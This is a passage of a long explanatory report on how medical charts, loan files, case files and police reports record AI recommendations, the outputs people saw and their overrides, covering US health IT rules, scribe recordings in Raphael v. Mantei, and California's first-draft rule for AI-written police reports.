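# Recording AI recommendations and human overrides in decision records

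## What a decision record is and what it can contain

Decision support is software that advises the person making a decision. It ranges from simple drug alerts to machine-learning models that score a loan applicant or mark a suspicious spot on a scan. The doctor, lender or caseworker who uses the software also keeps a decision record, which is the file about one decision on one person, such as a medical chart, loan file or case file. That record may omit the software's advice, the user's response to it, or both. Three invented cases show what can be missing.

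A man has a CT scan of his head after a fall, and an AI system flags a possible bleed. The radiologist opens the marked image, judges the bright spot to be a harmless calcification and reports "no acute bleed". An ordinary chart would hold the images, her report and the time she signed it. A doctor who opens the chart a week later can see her conclusion, but not that the AI system flagged a possible bleed or why she dismissed the flag.

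A woman applies for a loan to buy a van. The lender's model scores her well above the approval line, but the loan officer refuses her because the figures on her payslips do not add up and nobody answers the phone at the firm that issued them. Her file contains the application, the credit report and a refusal that gives the reason "unable to verify income". That reason is true, but nothing in the file shows that the model would have approved her.

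A neighbour rings a child-welfare hotline about a child left alone in the evenings. Software gives the referral a high risk score. The screener, who decides which calls go to an investigator, closes the referral. The file contains the caller's account, a short summary and a closing code. Even if it also contains the score, a reader cannot tell whether the screener weighed the score and disagreed with it or never looked at it.

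### The record, the system log and the audit trail

More information about each case is probably in a system log, which is the data that software automatically stores about its own operation, usually outside the decision record. In the radiologist's hospital, the AI system's log might hold the time the scan arrived, the result the system returned and any errors. The audit trail is the part of the log that shows who opened, entered or changed what, and when.

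Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Its definition of *audit trail* adds that the record should let someone reconstruct the events that led to a particular operation. Hospital writers often treat the two as the same thing. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) gives audit log, audit trail and event log as names for the same chronological list of who entered the system, when, from where and what they did. Casual users never see this list, and hospitals do not usually count it as part of the chart.

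An audit trail could show that the radiologist opened the marked image at 14:02 and signed her report at 14:09, but not whether she looked at the marked spot or what she made of it. Tewfik and colleagues add that vendors log different amounts of detail and that the logs contain errors. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audit logs of electronic health records do not capture the use of AI models, and that medicine has no broadly adopted standard for recording each use. Someone looking for the flag on the head scan might have to know that the AI system has its own log and look there.

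The records of a single decision can be scattered across several systems, as with the van loan. One program stores the model's score, another stores which lending rule applied to it, a third monitors whether the servers were running, and the officer's reason is in the loan file. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem" and proposes a single record per decision, with a section for human overrides. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many systems, even with complete technical logs, can store enough to replay a decision, meaning that the same model with the same inputs would return the same output, but too little for anyone to judge whether the process was appropriate. Replaying the van loan would reproduce the high score but would not show whether the officer had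 good grounds to distrust the payslips.

Some technical proposals use "decision record" to mean a kind of system log. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for governing clinical AI, uses it for an entry in which software records the context available to an AI agent, the agent's proposal, a critique of that proposal and the action that followed. Even a very detailed entry may be stored where no doctor or patient would come across it.

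### What a full record would hold

The table fills in a full record for the head scan. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry for the head scan |
|---|---|
| Displayed output | "Possible bleed, left temporal", with an outline on two images and no probability |
| Model version | Version 3.2, at the hospital's own alert threshold |
| Time | Flag on screen at 14:02, report signed at 14:09 |
| Order of judgement | Radiologist saw the flag before she had formed a view |
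| Action taken | Flag rejected, report of "no acute bleed" |
| Stated reason | "Calcification, unchanged since 2023 scan" |
| Known error rate | At this hospital, about one flag in four is a real bleed |

The displayed output is the part of the AI output that the person was shown, which can be much less than the system produced. Suppose the system calculated a probability of 41 percent and a map of the regions that contributed most to it, but displayed only the outline. A reader who later finds the 41 percent in a log may assume that the radiologist knew it. MedLog, the logging protocol that Noori and colleagues propose, guards against this by keeping a model's internal artifacts in a separate field from the outputs meant for patients or clinicians.

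The model's version matters because vendors and hospitals change models. If someone runs the man's scan again a year later and no flag appears, the cause may be an update or a new threshold. MedLog's entry for the model therefore identifies the version, references the documents that describe it and lists any edits made while it was in use.

The value of a person's judgement as a check depends on whether they made it before or after seeing the AI output. If the radiologist had read the scan and found nothing before opening the flag, the hospital would have two separate, conflicting opinions. If she saw the flag first, it may have influenced her reading, even if she rejected it. Timestamps alone rarely show which happened, because the audit trail records when the flag appeared and when she signed, but not what she thought beforehand. Her first impression is recorded only if the software prompts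 her to save it before displaying the flag. None of MedLog's nine core fields is reserved for a first impression, although one can hold traces of what clinicians did in the health record after viewing an output.

The stated reason is whatever the person enters, which may differ from the reason that moved them.

People are most likely to leave out the system's error rate, since it describes the system and not the patient, but nobody can judge a radiologist's decision to dismiss a flag without it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the system flags 19 of those 20 but also 59 of the 980 scans without one. Then 19 of its 78 flags are right, about one in four, and a radiologist who dismisses a flag is rejecting a warning that is usually wrong. If the system wrongly flagged only 5 of the 980, 19 of its 24 flags would be right, and dismissing one would need a much better reason.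 The record should hold the rate the hospital knew at the time, because the radiologist could not have used a figure worked out later. A link to the vendor's documentation is only a partial substitute, because its evaluation results predate deployment and the rate at a particular hospital can differ.

### Agreement, modification, override and non-response

An override is a decision that departs from an AI output the person was shown. The radiologist's dismissal is an override, and so is the loan officer's refusal if the score was on the screen. In an agreement, the person considers the output and decides in line with it. In a modification, the person accepts part of the output and changes the rest. For example, the radiologist accepts that there is a bleed but corrects its measured size, or the officer approves a smaller loan than the model supports. In a non-response, the system displays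 the output and the person does nothing with it, so the record contains neither agreement nor override.

The child-welfare case could be an override or a non-response, and the closing code is the same either way. Software that compares scores with outcomes and labels every mismatch an "override" would count the screener as disagreeing with a score she may never have read.

The problem is worse when screeners record only their overrides. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 high-scoring referrals in a year, with the score on the screen each time, and its screeners record 80 overrides. If they considered every score, they disagreed with 80 (8 percent) and agreed with 920. If they read only 400 scores, including the 80 they overrode, they disagreed with 20 percent of the scores they considered, agreed with 320, and did not look at 600. The files would be identical in both cases. A supervisor could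 not use them to tell whether the screeners trusted the software too much, because a file with no override could mean either that the screener carefully considered the score and agreed or that they never looked at it.

A radiology standard, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), makes finer distinctions. It specifies how imaging systems can store what happened to each AI result, with separate codes for results that the assessor accepted unchanged, accepted with modification, rejected or was unable to assess, for results that nobody assessed, and for findings that the assessor added because the AI had missed them. IHE Europe (2025) lists the standard as open for trial implementation since June 2025. The codes are stored in a status object, separate from the revised set of results that replaces the original. The revised set contains only what the assessor accepted, modified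 or added, so readers need the status object to distinguish a rejected result from one that nobody assessed.

Even these codes can mislead, depending on how they are assigned. IHE allows a machine to make the assessment, and allows the AI result to be compared with the radiologist's finished report instead of asking her. If the two match, the code is "accepted", even if she never opened the AI result. The opposite mistake is also possible. In one MedLog deployment, on a tetanus ward in Vietnam, the software classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted the clinician to interact with it and as "ignored" otherwise. An alert would therefore be classed as "ignored" if a doctor read it, looked at the patient and rightly saw no need to act.

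Regulators have begun to ask for more than a list of overrides, though not consistently. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, asks in one place for a log of each time a reviewer overrode the AI, with reasons. In another, it asks organisations to log review decisions generally, including the considerations behind them, which would cover reviews that ended in agreement. The difference matters legally in Britain, where a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier guidance that warned against reviewers who "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. The regulator's newer draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), tells organisations to record how the human took part. ICO's *Meaningful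 human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's answers and score, then rejects another with a click because of a low score. A record of only the final action would show a human decision in both cases, but not how the manager reached it.

### Four uses of one record

People keep decision records to continue the work, explain the decision to the person it affects, monitor the system, and have evidence in a dispute. The head scan example shows how hard it is for one entry to serve all four purposes.

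The doctor who takes over the man's care that night wants to know whether to watch for a bleed. "No acute bleed" is nearly enough for that purpose, and a chart cluttered with rejected AI marks could mislead a tired reader. IHE's standard addresses this concern by having the image archive hide rejected results from ordinary clinical view but keep them available to staff who check quality.

The man may want an explanation, in words he can follow, of what the archive doesn't show. Canadian federal rules suggest what such an explanation might include. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* concerns an AI assistant that advises government pay staff, who make the decision in each case. When a decision denies someone a benefit or service, the explanation to that person must cover the system's role, its output, and a justification with the main factors behind the decision. By that standard,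 the man's explanation should include the flag even though the radiologist rejected it.

The engineers who monitor the system need a record of every flag, including the ones nobody opened, in codes they can count, with the model version and what later happened to the patient. One well-written sentence about one scan is of little help to them. They also need honest reasons for overrides. If the radiologist dismissed a flag because it looked like the fourth false alarm of the day, the engineers should know, since they could learn from it that the threshold is too low.

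Suppose that the spot was a bleed after all, and the man sues. Dean Sittig, a researcher in medical informatics, says in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* that the chart should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided. Even if she was wrong, her mistake then looks "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness". But James Flynn, who acts for hospitals at the law firm Epstein Becker Green, warns that keeping too much AI material creates its own exposure in litigation. His colleague Alaap Shah would put only content that a clinician has reviewed in the chart, and keep drafts under a retention policy and confidence scores in technical files. MedLog's design also allows for a log outside the legal medical record, which is the data a hospital designates as its official record of a patient's care, but the aim there is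 to limit how much patient data the log exposes.

This separation keeps the chart readable, but a patient who obtains only the chart may never learn that there was a flag. Whether he can get the rest depends on the rules of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can require the other to hand over documents and data. The radiologist has only one box to type in, and her readers need different things from it. "Calcification, unchanged since 2023" is enough for the night doctor and the court. "Fourth false alarm today" would be useful to the engineers, but the hospital's lawyer would much prefer that she leave it out.

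## Whether health records keep the AI output a clinician saw

A hospital that uses an AI system usually has some trace of each output, but often in a data store that the next doctor cannot open and the patient has never heard of. Few of these traces show what the clinician saw on the screen when deciding. The flag on the head scan could be stored in any of five places, which differ in what they hold, how long they keep it, and who can retrieve it.

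### Where the flag is stored

The scan goes first to the AI vendor's software, which may run on the vendor's server or on a machine in the hospital. This software is the most likely place to find the full output, including the 41 percent probability that the radiologist never saw. The contract mostly determines how long the vendor keeps that output, because US federal law, unlike the EU's AI Act, sets no general minimum retention period for AI logs. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. A hospital that switches vendors can therefore lose the old log unless it asks for a copy first. Hospital staff might be able to see the log only through a dashboard, and a patient who wants an entry has to go through the hospital.

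The result then goes to the hospital's image archive. Medicare requires hospitals to keep scans and imaging reports for at least five years, and some state laws require longer. The Medicare rule does not mention AI marks, so a hospital must decide whether the outline on the man's scan is part of the study or a working aid that it may delete. Radiologists and the archive's administrators can usually retrieve whatever the hospital keeps, but a ward doctor sees only what the archive sends to the ordinary viewer.

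If the flag also triggered a message to someone such as the emergency doctor, the electronic health record's alert log may hold another trace of it. The log typically lists the alert's name, the patient, the user, the time, the button the user pressed and any override reason. The hospital's informatics staff use it to find alerts that interrupt people for no benefit, and the hospital generally decides how long to keep it. The log may identify an alert without storing its wording, so if somebody has since rewritten the alert, the current text will differ from what the doctor saw.

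The audit trail also records that the radiologist opened the marked image at 14:02. HIPAA requires hospitals to have a way to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but it does not set a retention period for the logs. Many hospitals keep them for six years, the period HIPAA sets for policies and other required documents. Compliance staff can run reports from the audit trail, but clinicians usually cannot.

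The last of the five is the legal medical record, which Medicare requires hospitals to keep for at least five years. It is the easiest to obtain but the least likely to contain the flag. It normally holds the signed report and nothing about the AI result, unless the radiologist mentioned the flag or hospital policy includes AI results in the record.

HIPAA gives patients access to the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, even if the hospital hasn't designated those records as part of its legal record. This arguably includes a flag that a radiologist looked at before reporting, even if it exists only in the image archive. The case for including the audit trail is weaker because it concerns staff conduct. A patient who asks for "my records", however, will probably get only the chart. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a November 2026 rule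 shortens the deadline for answering access requests from 30 days to 15.

### Generated, displayed and viewed

Software can generate an output that a clinician never sees. Hospitals often test a new alert in silent mode, in which the software calculates and logs each alert but displays nothing. Counting those log entries as displayed warnings would wrongly suggest that many doctors ignored them. Ordinary settings can also keep an alert from reaching a doctor. The software may send it to nurses but not doctors, or hold it back because the same alert appeared an hour earlier.

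It is even harder to establish whether a person viewed a displayed output. A risk score often appears as a coloured number in one column of a patient list. A doctor who opens a list of 30 patients may have to scroll to see all 30 scores, and the audit trail may record only that the list was opened. A pop-up that the doctor has to close provides better evidence, because the click shows that the window was in front of someone, though a click after half a second is poor evidence that they read it.

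The head-scan flag is a single event, but many hospital scores change throughout the day, which can make even the displayed value hard to recover. Suppose a hospital uses a score from 0 to 100 to identify patients who may be deteriorating. The software recalculates it every 15 minutes and shows an alert at 60. A nurse measures a fast pulse and low blood pressure at 13:50 but is too busy to enter them until 14:10. The 14:00 calculation does not include them and gives 48. A doctor opens the patient list at 14:12, sees 48 and moves on. The 14:15 calculation includes the new readings and gives 63.

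A year later, an investigator wants to know what score the doctor saw at 14:00. If the hospital kept only the latest score, or the highest of each day, it no longer has the 48 that the doctor saw. The investigator could rerun the model on the data in the chart. But the chart lists the pulse and blood pressure under 13:50, when the nurse measured them, so a rerun for 14:00 includes them even though the original score did not. The rerun gives 63, which makes it look as if the doctor ignored a score above the alert line.

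To reproduce the score of 48, the investigator needs the time of each measurement and the time someone entered it. She also needs the original value of any laboratory result that the laboratory later corrected, and the version of the model then in use. Even then, she has only the score the software generated at 14:00. If the doctor's list had been open since 13:40 without refreshing, it may still have displayed the 13:30 score.

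Storing every score takes very little space. A score calculated every 15 minutes adds 96 entries a day for each patient, or about 14 million a year in a hospital with 400 patients, but each entry is only a number and a timestamp. The inputs behind each score take up more space. Even a complete series of scores doesn't show which one was on the screen when a clinician looked. To record that, the software would have to save the displayed value each time a clinician opened the page.

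The same problem is worse for AI summaries of a patient's chart. A language model condenses years of notes into a few paragraphs, which the doctor reads in a side panel before seeing the patient. If the software does not save the summary and the doctor does not copy it into a note, it is lost when the panel closes. Running the model again may not reproduce it, because the chart has grown, the vendor may have changed the model, and language models can word the same material differently each time.

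The most important thing about a lost AI summary may be what it omitted. Suppose a doctor relied on a summary that left out a blood thinner mentioned in a specialist's letter three years ago. Because the letter is in the chart, a later reader will conclude that the doctor had the information and overlooked it. Only the saved summary could show otherwise. Saving it would take very little storage compared with a CT scan, but a hospital has reason to hesitate, because mistakes in an unreviewed summary can mislead the next doctor or be repeated in the next summary.

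### Standards for storing outputs and responses

The technology to keep much of this already exists. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, governs how a health record system gets advice from outside software. When a doctor opens a chart or signs an order, the record system sends the software a request with details of the patient and the user. The software returns one or more "cards", each with a short message, the source of the advice and sometimes a suggested action. A card can also list override reasons for the doctor to choose from.

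The record system can then send the service a feedback message that identifies the card and gives the time and the outcome, either "accepted" or "overridden". For an override, it can add the reason the doctor picked and a typed comment. This comes close to the record of an override that a reviewer would want, but it has two weaknesses. The message goes to whoever runs the service, which may be a vendor, so it does not by itself put anything in the patient's chart. The standard also provides no message for a card that the doctor ignored, so the service's log looks the same whether the doctor read the card and did nothing, never noticed it, or worked in a hospital that had not switched feedback on.

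FHIR, HL7's main standard for exchanging health data, can describe where a piece of information came from. Its record type for risk assessments can hold a predicted probability, along with the method and data behind it. A separate record type, Provenance, can attach to that assessment and identify the software that produced it, the time, and any person who verified it. For a note that a model drafted and a doctor checked, Provenance could list both with their roles. But a Provenance entry has to point to something the system has stored, so it can't describe a risk score that the hospital never saved. A doctor who looks at a score and disregards it also may not create any new item that Provenance could attach to.

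Image archives use a third standard, DICOM, which offers more than one way to store an AI result. The AI software can save a copy of the scan with the outline drawn into the image. This preserves what the image looked like, but other software cannot easily search or count such results. The AI software can also save a structured report with a code for the finding, measurements and the coordinates of the marked area. An engineer can search thousands of these reports, but different viewing programs may draw the outline differently or leave out the probability. A hospital that wants both to analyse its AI results and to prove what the radiologist saw may need to save both.

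Archives also need a policy on rejected results. Under the IHE standard, they would keep these results but hide them. One reason not to delete them is that deletion can make the system look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, the system flagged 78 scans in every 1,000 and was right about 19 of them. If radiologists reject the 59 false flags and the archive deletes them, only the 19 correct flags will remain, and an auditor will think the system's flags are always right when only about a quarter are. Deletion would also remove any correct flag that a radiologist mistakenly rejected, which is the result an inquiry would most need. It is a separate question whether radiologists decide differently when they know that the hospital keeps rejected flags.

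### What US certification rules require

None of these standards requires a hospital to keep an AI output. The closest thing to a national rule on what health record software must be able to store comes from ONC, the US health department office that certifies such software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians had a certified system, according to ONC survey data.

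ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule required certified software to have a feedback function for some decision support. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a limited set of identified users must be able to export the feedback in a computer-readable format. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment the user made.

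The words "some decision support" exclude most of what people now call AI. The proposal that ONC (2023) presented would have applied the function to all decision support, but the final rule limited it to "evidence-based" tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023) omits this limit when it lists the feedback fields, but it does give the definitions that determine which tools the function covers. A tool is "predictive" if it derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce an output such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. This includes simple regression models as well as machine learning and large language models. A tool is evidence-based if the software actively presents it to users to inform a patient's care and it is not predictive.

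A fixed rule that reminds doctors to test the kidneys of patients with diabetes would therefore need a feedback export, but a model trained to predict kidney failure or a language model that summarizes charts would not. Some fixed rules are also exempt, because the requirement does not cover evidence-based tools that use none of the listed types of data, which include diagnoses, medications and allergies (ONC, 2024). The head-scan flag is probably exempt both because imaging AI is predictive and because it often runs outside the certified record system.

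Even where the function is compulsory, the export need not include the words or number shown on the screen, although it must identify the intervention. The rule requires developers to build the function, but it does not require hospitals to use it or doctors to leave comments. Certification figures therefore measure how many hospitals could export such feedback, and far fewer may do so.

HTI-1 separately required developers to supply 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. These described the tool rather than any one decision, and included who built and funded it, its intended use, its training data, and how well it performed in tests. HIMSS's list includes the validity of the tool's predictions in local data, when available, which is close to the local error rate that a full decision record would contain.

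ONC's HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), changes these requirements. It cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

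The feedback export, in paragraph (b)(11)(ii)(C) of the certification rules, appears to survive the final HTI-5 rule. The proposed version, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), would have renumbered that paragraph and kept it. According to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), the paragraphs that the final rule removes from the decision-support criterion are (iv), (v) and (vi), which contain the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

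The health department proposed removing 13 privacy and security criteria, including three audit-trail criteria that cover logging actions on health information, protecting logs against tampering, and producing audit reports. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that the department abandoned the plan for all 13 after most commenters objected. Pennic likewise reports that the final rule preserves the privacy and security requirements. Under a schedule that ONC drew up before the final rule, decision-support software has until the end of 2027 to meet such requirements.

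| Requirement for certified software | Before HTI-5 | Proposed HTI-5 (December 2025) | Final HTI-5 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback export for evidence-based tools | Required | Kept, renumbered | Not among the reported removals |
| Feedback export for predictive tools | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Required | Removed | Removed |
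| Risk management for predictive tools | Required | Removed | Removed |
| Audit-trail criteria | Required | Removed | Kept |

ONC's main argument against the source attributes was that nobody used them. The proposal noted that after almost a year there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. ONC had also seen no evidence that they led hospitals to choose better tools, although it had once estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because evidence of use would mostly be in the private logs of hospitals and vendors, and a year is a short time to study purchasing decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside, but argues that the real readers were the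 hospital committees that buy and monitor AI tools. Some public commenters made the same point, and a large majority of the comments opposed removing the attributes.

By Gayed's account, ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, which include the audit trail, partly because small and rural providers feared they lacked the bargaining power to get those functions written into contracts. Yet from December 28, a small hospital that wants to know a predictive tool's training data and test results will have to get that information by contract. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers cannot easily verify security for themselves, but a rural hospital can hardly verify a vendor's training data either.

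HTI-5 also makes it less likely that researchers will learn how the remaining feedback function performs. HTI-1 added decision support to a programme in which developers tested their products in real use and published the results. Gayed reports that HTI-5 ends the annual testing plans and limits the published results to certain data-exchange interfaces. Such results can show how often users accept or reject information. For example, ASTP/ONC cites figures from the developer Oracle Health, whose users each month added about 491,000 medications from outside records to their patients' lists and rejected 2.69 million. Comparable counts for AI outputs would give researchers a starting point.

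Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep such counts themselves, including the alerts their staff override and the time each review takes. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate after human review was 84 percent. If reviewers let all the AI's approvals stand, they approved about 58 percent of the requests it had not approved (22 of every 38). The share was higher if they also rejected some of the requests it had approved.

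## AI drafts of medical notes and police reports

Some AI outputs are drafts that a person edits and signs. A doctor who corrects a draft overwrites it, whereas a radiologist can reject an AI flag without changing it. Unless someone saves the first version, a later reader sees only the signed text and cannot tell which sentences the software wrote or which of its errors the doctor caught. Clinics, police departments, courts and legislators therefore have to decide whether the record should include the first version.

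### How an ambient scribe produces a note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* describes the usual sequence. The doctor gets the patient's consent, and the software records the conversation. Speech recognition turns the recording into a verbatim transcript. A machine-learning model then picks out what it classes as clinically relevant and arranges it in a standard format, such as complaint, findings, assessment and plan. The doctor reviews and signs the draft before it goes into the patient's medical record.

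Information can be lost at each step. Suppose a woman comes in about a sore knee and mentions at the door that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs. The recording has her words, but the draft may leave them out because the rest of the visit was about her knee, and the doctor may sign without noticing. Or the draft may include them, and the doctor may delete the line because she thinks it trivial. The signed note is the same either way. Only the first draft shows whether the doctor removed the symptom or never saw it on the page, and only the recording or transcript shows that the woman mentioned it.

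The malpractice insurer TMLT warns in *Using AI medical scribes* that these systems may miss critical information, mistranscribe medical terms and omit things that nobody said aloud. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026, but quotes a physician-lawyer who adds that "that doesn't mean there are zero".

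### What vendors and clinics keep

One visit can produce audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* advises hospital lawyers to determine how long each is kept and who can access it. Most published retention figures are for audio. In 2024, *Virtual Scribing*, by the malpractice insurer COPIC, called audio retention "completely vendor-dependent". At the time, one leading vendor kept recordings for a full year, although the trend was towards shorter periods. In a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, the patient alleges that the clinic told him his audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*. Retention of transcripts and first drafts probably varies just as much, since it also depends on the vendor's contract and the clinic's policy.

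Clinics have decent reasons to delete recordings of visits. The recordings pick up side remarks that nobody meant for the chart, and storing and reviewing them costs money. COPIC recommends erasing them at short, regular intervals, partly to reassure patients. Canadian privacy law is another reason, according to Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes*, which tells clinicians to consider whether they need to keep recordings and transcripts at all. Some patients would also want recordings deleted. Becker's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that the Sharp patient learned of the recording only by reading his visit notes and objects that it was made without his consent. But if a clinic deletes both the audio and the draft, it loses the only means of checking the note.

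### Raphael v. Mantei

In March 2026, an automated scribe listened to Gail Renee Raphael's last appointment with her primary care doctor, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* The fullest public account is Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the American Medical Association, which took the clinic's side in the case. The appointment was by video with a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find a rheumatologist who would treat Raphael, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. The clinic's scribe, DAX, recorded the audio and drafted a summary for the doctor to edit. Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction (an order made early in a case) that would give her the recording.

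Washington patients have a statutory right to examine and copy their recorded health care information. Raphael lost because of an exception in Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.090*, which lets a provider refuse access to information that it compiled and uses solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. On August 7 the court gave "administrative purpose" its ordinary meaning, "for the internal operation or use of an institution". It found that helping doctors with the time-consuming job of writing up a visit was such a purpose, so the clinic could withhold the recording.

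The American Medical Association and two Washington associations, one of doctors and one of hospitals, had filed a brief supporting this result. They argued that only the final note is used to provide care, because only it reflects the physician's professional judgement. They described recordings and transcripts as temporary tools, like dictation or handwritten notes. They said a ruling for Raphael would extend the records law to a new kind of preliminary material.

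The decision does not bind other courts, and if it settled only the request for an injunction, a later ruling in Raphael's own case could differ. It interprets one state's statute, whereas the federal right of access under HIPAA depends on whether a provider uses a record to make decisions about the patient. The decision concerned a recording, and Raphael had not asked for a first draft, but the court's reasoning would seem to cover one too, since a draft also helps the doctor write the note.

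The word "solely" may cause trouble in a later case. A clinic that replays recordings to check its notes could probably rely on the words "quality assurance" in the same exception, but a doctor who replays one to decide on a dose is using it for care. In a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital, the plaintiffs allege that the scribe's vendor took recordings offsite to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). If that happened at a Washington clinic, a patient could argue that product development is the vendor's business and not the clinic's administration.

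Raphael's loss also leaves open what a patient could get in a malpractice suit. The statutory right of access requires only a written request, and the provider has up to 15 working days to respond. Discovery exists only within a lawsuit and has its own rules, and Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* puts discovery requests in a separate section from patient access. Material that a clinic may refuse to a patient who requests it can still be available to a patient who sues. Henry reports the medical associations' position that all these aids should be protected from discovery as well. Neither a request nor a lawsuit helps if the file has been deleted. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70.02.080* requires a provider to tell the patient when the requested information does not exist, and a provider that deletes files after 30 days could truthfully give that answer.

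### Draft One and police reports

Police officers use similar software to draft reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments that have adopted AI.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the body camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. The officer enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and can type or dictate further details. Draft One turns all this into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. The officer edits the narrative, then types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it and believes it matches his recollection.

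In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft disappeared. An Axon product manager had explained at a public roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Some departments could not list the reports that officers had written with the software. Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they were not searchable. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

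Axon has since added a setting that lets a department retain the original draft. The setting was announced for December 2025 and is described in the guide of May 2026. The guide also describes a report on the software's use across all of a department's officers. The audit trail records who requested a draft, which footage it was made from, and the text of the statement the officer signed. It can also show that an officer was refused a draft for one type of incident and then changed the incident type to get one.

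The retention setting is off by default, however, and it saves only the unedited draft, not the officer's successive edits. A more awkward gap is that Draft One does not store the details the officer types or dictates beforehand, although it works them into the narrative. The audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. Suppose the saved draft contains the sentence "he clenched his fists", but nobody on the audio mentions fists. The officer may have supplied that detail, or the software may have made it up. Comparing the draft with the signed report would suggest that it came from the software even if the officer had supplied it.

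Departments can also require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10 and 40 percent, before submitting a report. At the lowest setting, an officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Axon counts moved words as changed, so moving one paragraph might be enough. Meeting the threshold is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the facts.

### California's first-draft rule

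California's SB 524 requires retention. The governor signed it on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 13663 of the Penal Code. California was the first state to require officers to disclose AI drafting publicly, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), a police report written with AI must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that the facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft, defined as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report.

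The bill originally required agencies to keep every draft before the final report (LegiPlex). A police association told KVPR (2025) that this would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability, and it called the signed version an improvement. One saved draft is still enough to show the net difference between what the software wrote and what the officer signed, but not the order or timing of the edits.

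| Material | Ambient scribe in a US clinic | AI-drafted police report in California |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Mostly up to vendor and clinic; reported periods run from about 30 days to a year | Audit trail must identify it; SB 524 sets no retention period for it |
| First AI draft | Mostly up to vendor and clinic | Kept as long as the signed report |
| Edits between draft and signature | Mostly up to vendor and clinic | No duty under SB 524; Draft One does not save them |
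| Signed text | Rules for medical records | Rules for official reports |

SB 524 ensures that there is a first draft for a defendant to request, but does not give the defendant a right to see it. EFF supported the bill so that judges and defence lawyers could see which parts of a report the officer wrote. In a press release from the bill's author in the California Senate, the California Public Defenders Association said that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors. Elsewhere, prosecutors have sometimes acted on their own. EFF notes that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses narratives written with AI help, which avoids the problem of drafts.

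### Whether a draft is like dictation

The medical associations' argument for leaving preparatory material out of the record has four steps:

1. The signed note is the record of care, because clinicians treat the patient from it and the signer answers for what it contains.
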